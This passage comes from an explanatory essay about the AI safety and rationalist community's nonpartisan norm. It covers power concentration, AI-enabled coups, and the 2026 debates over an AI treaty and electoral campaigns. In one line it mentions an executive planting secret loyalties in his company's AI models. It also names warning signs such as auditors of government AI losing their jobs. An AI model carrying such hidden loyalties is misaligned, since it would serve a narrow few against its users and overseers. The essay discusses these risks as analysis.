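According to the post, research suffers too, because very little of the movement's money can pay for work that is necessarily political. Researchers and funders want to look nonpartisan, and many donors prefer, or are legally obliged, to give only to charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which may not campaign for or against candidates. The post argues that this restriction is easier to get around than many people realise. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk, for example, ran such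 a charity alongside a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which allows more political activity. But a charity may lawfully study AI-enabled coups without a sister organisation, so tax law can't explain why so few did.

The post also says that most organisations do not analyse the political situation and that those that do probably keep their analysis to themselves, so everyone who needs one has to start from scratch. It says some members still picture the US government as working roughly as it did under Joe Biden with "some Republican flavoring", which is why the 2025 cuts to foreign aid surprised them.

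The discussion under the post suggests what a better picture would have included. The cuts came from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. One commenter doubted that winning over members of Congress would have helped stop the cuts, and asked whether the useful step would have been political at all, or just being friends with Musk. If the commenter is right, counting votes in Congress would have been misleading, because one unelected man had more influence over the outcome than a majority of legislators who liked foreign aid. The basic method of research on power concentration is to ask who can really decide and who could stop them. A community that had practised this on current politicians would probably have been better prepared for AI, and perhaps for the aid cuts.

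A commenter on the essay about second causes blames the aversion for something more serious. The commenter argues that people who cared about safety were "allergic to the left" and so lacked its suspicion of commercial motives, and that many joined AI companies to work on alignment, only for those companies to end up racing one another. The essay's author replied that most employees of AI companies are fairly apolitical and like working on interesting technology, and that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes it a poor ally for people who think AI could end the world. Neither gave figures, but the commenter plausibly suggests that people who avoid political argument may also miss political warnings about their own employers, a drawback the blindspot post doesn't mention.

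The evidence for all of these drawbacks is the testimony and judgement of forum users. The blindspot post repeatedly uses "I suspect" and "I expect", and doesn't identify an AI project that anyone abandoned because of the norm. It argues that most of the community should remain largely nonpartisan, because open partisanship can antagonise opponents, lose funding and divide the movement. It recommends that a few people speak frankly in their own names, as the journalist Kelsey Piper does, without claiming to represent a cause. It also recommends that organisations commission political analysis, even if they keep it private, and that the hosts of events and forums say they restrict partisan speech for practical reasons, so that nobody takes the silence as a judgement on the subject.

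That last proposal would cost almost nothing and would fix the problem of misread silence that Critch noticed in 2021.

The post also suggests that advocacy movements be bipartisan instead of nonpartisan, with open partisans on each side, as the cryptocurrency industry has when it lobbies. But effective altruists lean heavily one way, and the author admits to not knowing what to do about that. *There may have been a time when EA's should have stayed out*, a member's comment on the post, calls stopping Trump the most important task in the world and says that nobody can coherently be both an effective altruist and a Trump supporter. A Republican who cared about AI would reasonably have taken that as a request to leave.

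### Why power concentration strains the rule

Nonpartisan researchers usually show readers they are fair by applying the same standard to everyone, which on most subjects leads them to criticize both parties. On power concentration, the same standard may lead them to criticize only one party at a time, because the United States has one president at a time and only a sitting president can misuse the office.

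Suppose a researcher lists ten warning signs that a head of government is using AI to escape control. One is that autonomous weapons answer to the president personally, and another is that officials who audit the government's AI systems lose their jobs. She applies the list to the last two presidents, who belong to different parties, and finds two signs under one and seven under the other. Supporters of the second president will see an attack, even though she treated both the same way. But if she softens the findings to make the two presidents look equal, she will actually be partisan, because she will have changed the evidence to help one side.

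The numbers are invented, but a commenter on the blindspot post proposed something similar to evening them out. The commenter suggested that if 80 per cent of forum members supported one party and 20 per cent the other, members of the smaller group should post four times as often, so that each side got equal space. This might keep a forum civil, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a particular president was dangerous, because the answer doesn't depend on how many people argue each side.

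The researcher could show that she is fair by applying the same list to the next president and the one after that. Economists and judges build reputations for independence this way. But it takes years, and if she is right about the danger, there may not be another ordinary change of government. Misalignment researchers don't have this problem, because a misaligned AI system doesn't belong to a political party.

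The experiments on motivated reasoning suggest that some readers would misjudge even a perfect analysis of this kind, but that the misjudgement has limits and clear presentation reduces it. So the researcher has good reason to publish her list of signs before she applies it, state what would change her mind, and leave out her opinions on taxes. Under the distinction between load-bearing and hobby politics, naming a president would be load-bearing if the finding depended on it, and a joke about his voters would not. The essay lists among the movement's central aims that humanity should not be "fully disempowered", which would cover a takeover by a few people at least as well as one by machines.

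Naming a company raises a different problem. Saying that a certain chief executive could plant secret loyalties in his company's models takes no party's side, so the nonpartisan norm doesn't rule it out. But it might offend the writer's friends, since many members of the AI safety community helped found the leading AI companies or work there. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, who said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". If writers used invented companies to describe corporate coups, loyalty and career concerns could explain that choice as easily as the nonpartisan norm could, and dropping the norm wouldn't remove those motives.

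### The turn to law and elections

By 2026 some of the most prominent rationalists had begun to seek public and political support. According to Transformer, MIRI's leaders had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction. In February, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, met Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices in Berkeley. In March, Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic that drew somewhere from a few dozen to a couple of hundred people.

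In April, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which became one of the most popular LessWrong posts of the past year. He argues that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI it will probably kill everybody, so a ban has to work everywhere. Data centres would be just as dangerous if they were legal only in Iceland. Closing 5 per cent of AI research wouldn't save 5 per cent of the people, because the rest of the industry would reach the same point slightly later. For the same reason, he says, attacks on individual executives or companies can't help, and they are also wrong. Earlier that month, somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

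Yudkowsky wants a treaty under which governments gather the expensive chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country refused to comply and diplomacy failed, states would enforce the treaty with conventional airstrikes. He openly calls for force, but he wants it to come from a few known sources and follow rules people can learn, so that they can predict and avoid it. He also reports that the drafters of a proposed national pause on new data centres added export restrictions after he pointed out that they were missing, and that politicians are sometimes far more sensible than his libertarian reading had led him to expect.

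The treaty doesn't break Yudkowsky's 2007 advice, since a treaty isn't a party, but it could affect power concentration in both directions. The supervision would make it very hard for one company to build an overwhelming system in secret, but it would also give a few governments physical control of the most powerful computers in the world. The predictable rules Yudkowsky insists on would protect people against arbitrary enforcement, but somebody would still have to stop the supervisors from using the machines themselves. Ngo had warned of this kind of centralised control a year earlier.

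Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, replied that laws need electoral pressure behind them because politicians act when an issue threatens their re-election. He doesn't share Yudkowsky's confidence that AI will cause extinction, but thinks people who do should accept his conclusion. Majorities of Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law. More Americans have supported than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but the embargo remains. On this view, the 8 in 10 Americans who want AI under human control will get little from Congress until some of them vote based on that issue.

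He adds that opponents of regulation will spend on elections whatever the safety movement does, and says they have pledged billions of dollars. Transformer's figures for one leading network are far lower, though still large for a single issue. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million.

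Kuperman proposed that Dustin Moskovitz run for president. A commenter couldn't see how he could win, and compared a 10 per cent chance of persuading an ordinary president to sign a treaty with a 1 per cent chance of electing an ideal one. On those made-up odds, persuasion is ten times as likely to work. Kuperman answered that the two plans are compatible, and that politicians won't be persuadable until a campaign shows them that voters care. Someone worried mainly about power concentration might have objected instead that the plan would put the AI safety field's main donor in charge of the US government. This wouldn't be an AI-enabled power grab, because an elected president is subject to checks, but it is an odd proposal for a movement that wants to be trusted with the question of who controls AI.

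Another commenter wondered whom Kuperman was arguing against, since members had already urged one another to support Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two state legislators who have sponsored AI safety bills. The movement had also tried electoral politics in 2022, when donors close to effective altruism helped make AI policy researcher Carrick Flynn's campaign for a congressional seat in Oregon one of the best-funded primary campaigns in US history. According to a later EA Forum post, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, Flynn got about half as many votes as the winner. Most of the analysis that followed was about how to win next time. The post argued that the movement would do better to influence officials already in office, and that holding office would be somewhere between useless and harmful.

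Most of this activity concerns extinction. Yudkowsky and Kuperman both use the word in their titles, and a treaty against superintelligence would leave a president free to use less advanced systems against his opponents. The people who connect AI to unaccountable power are mostly organisers from outside the rationalist community. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that lost jobs, surveillance and data centres share one cause, a set of billionaire investors and executives who "have no guardrails" and want to concentrate power in their companies. Transformer attributes a similar view to Sanders.

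McCoy's framing could make many more people aware of power concentration than a forum post would. But it also ties the issue to the left's other complaints against business, which is the kind of bundling that *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* warns about. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement of this kind would drop extinction in favour of causes that draw a crowd. It might also drop the risk of political leaders using AI to seize power. McCoy blames investors and executives, but Davidson's main example of an AI-enabled coup involves a president, and a campaign against billionaires could end up giving the presidency more control over AI.
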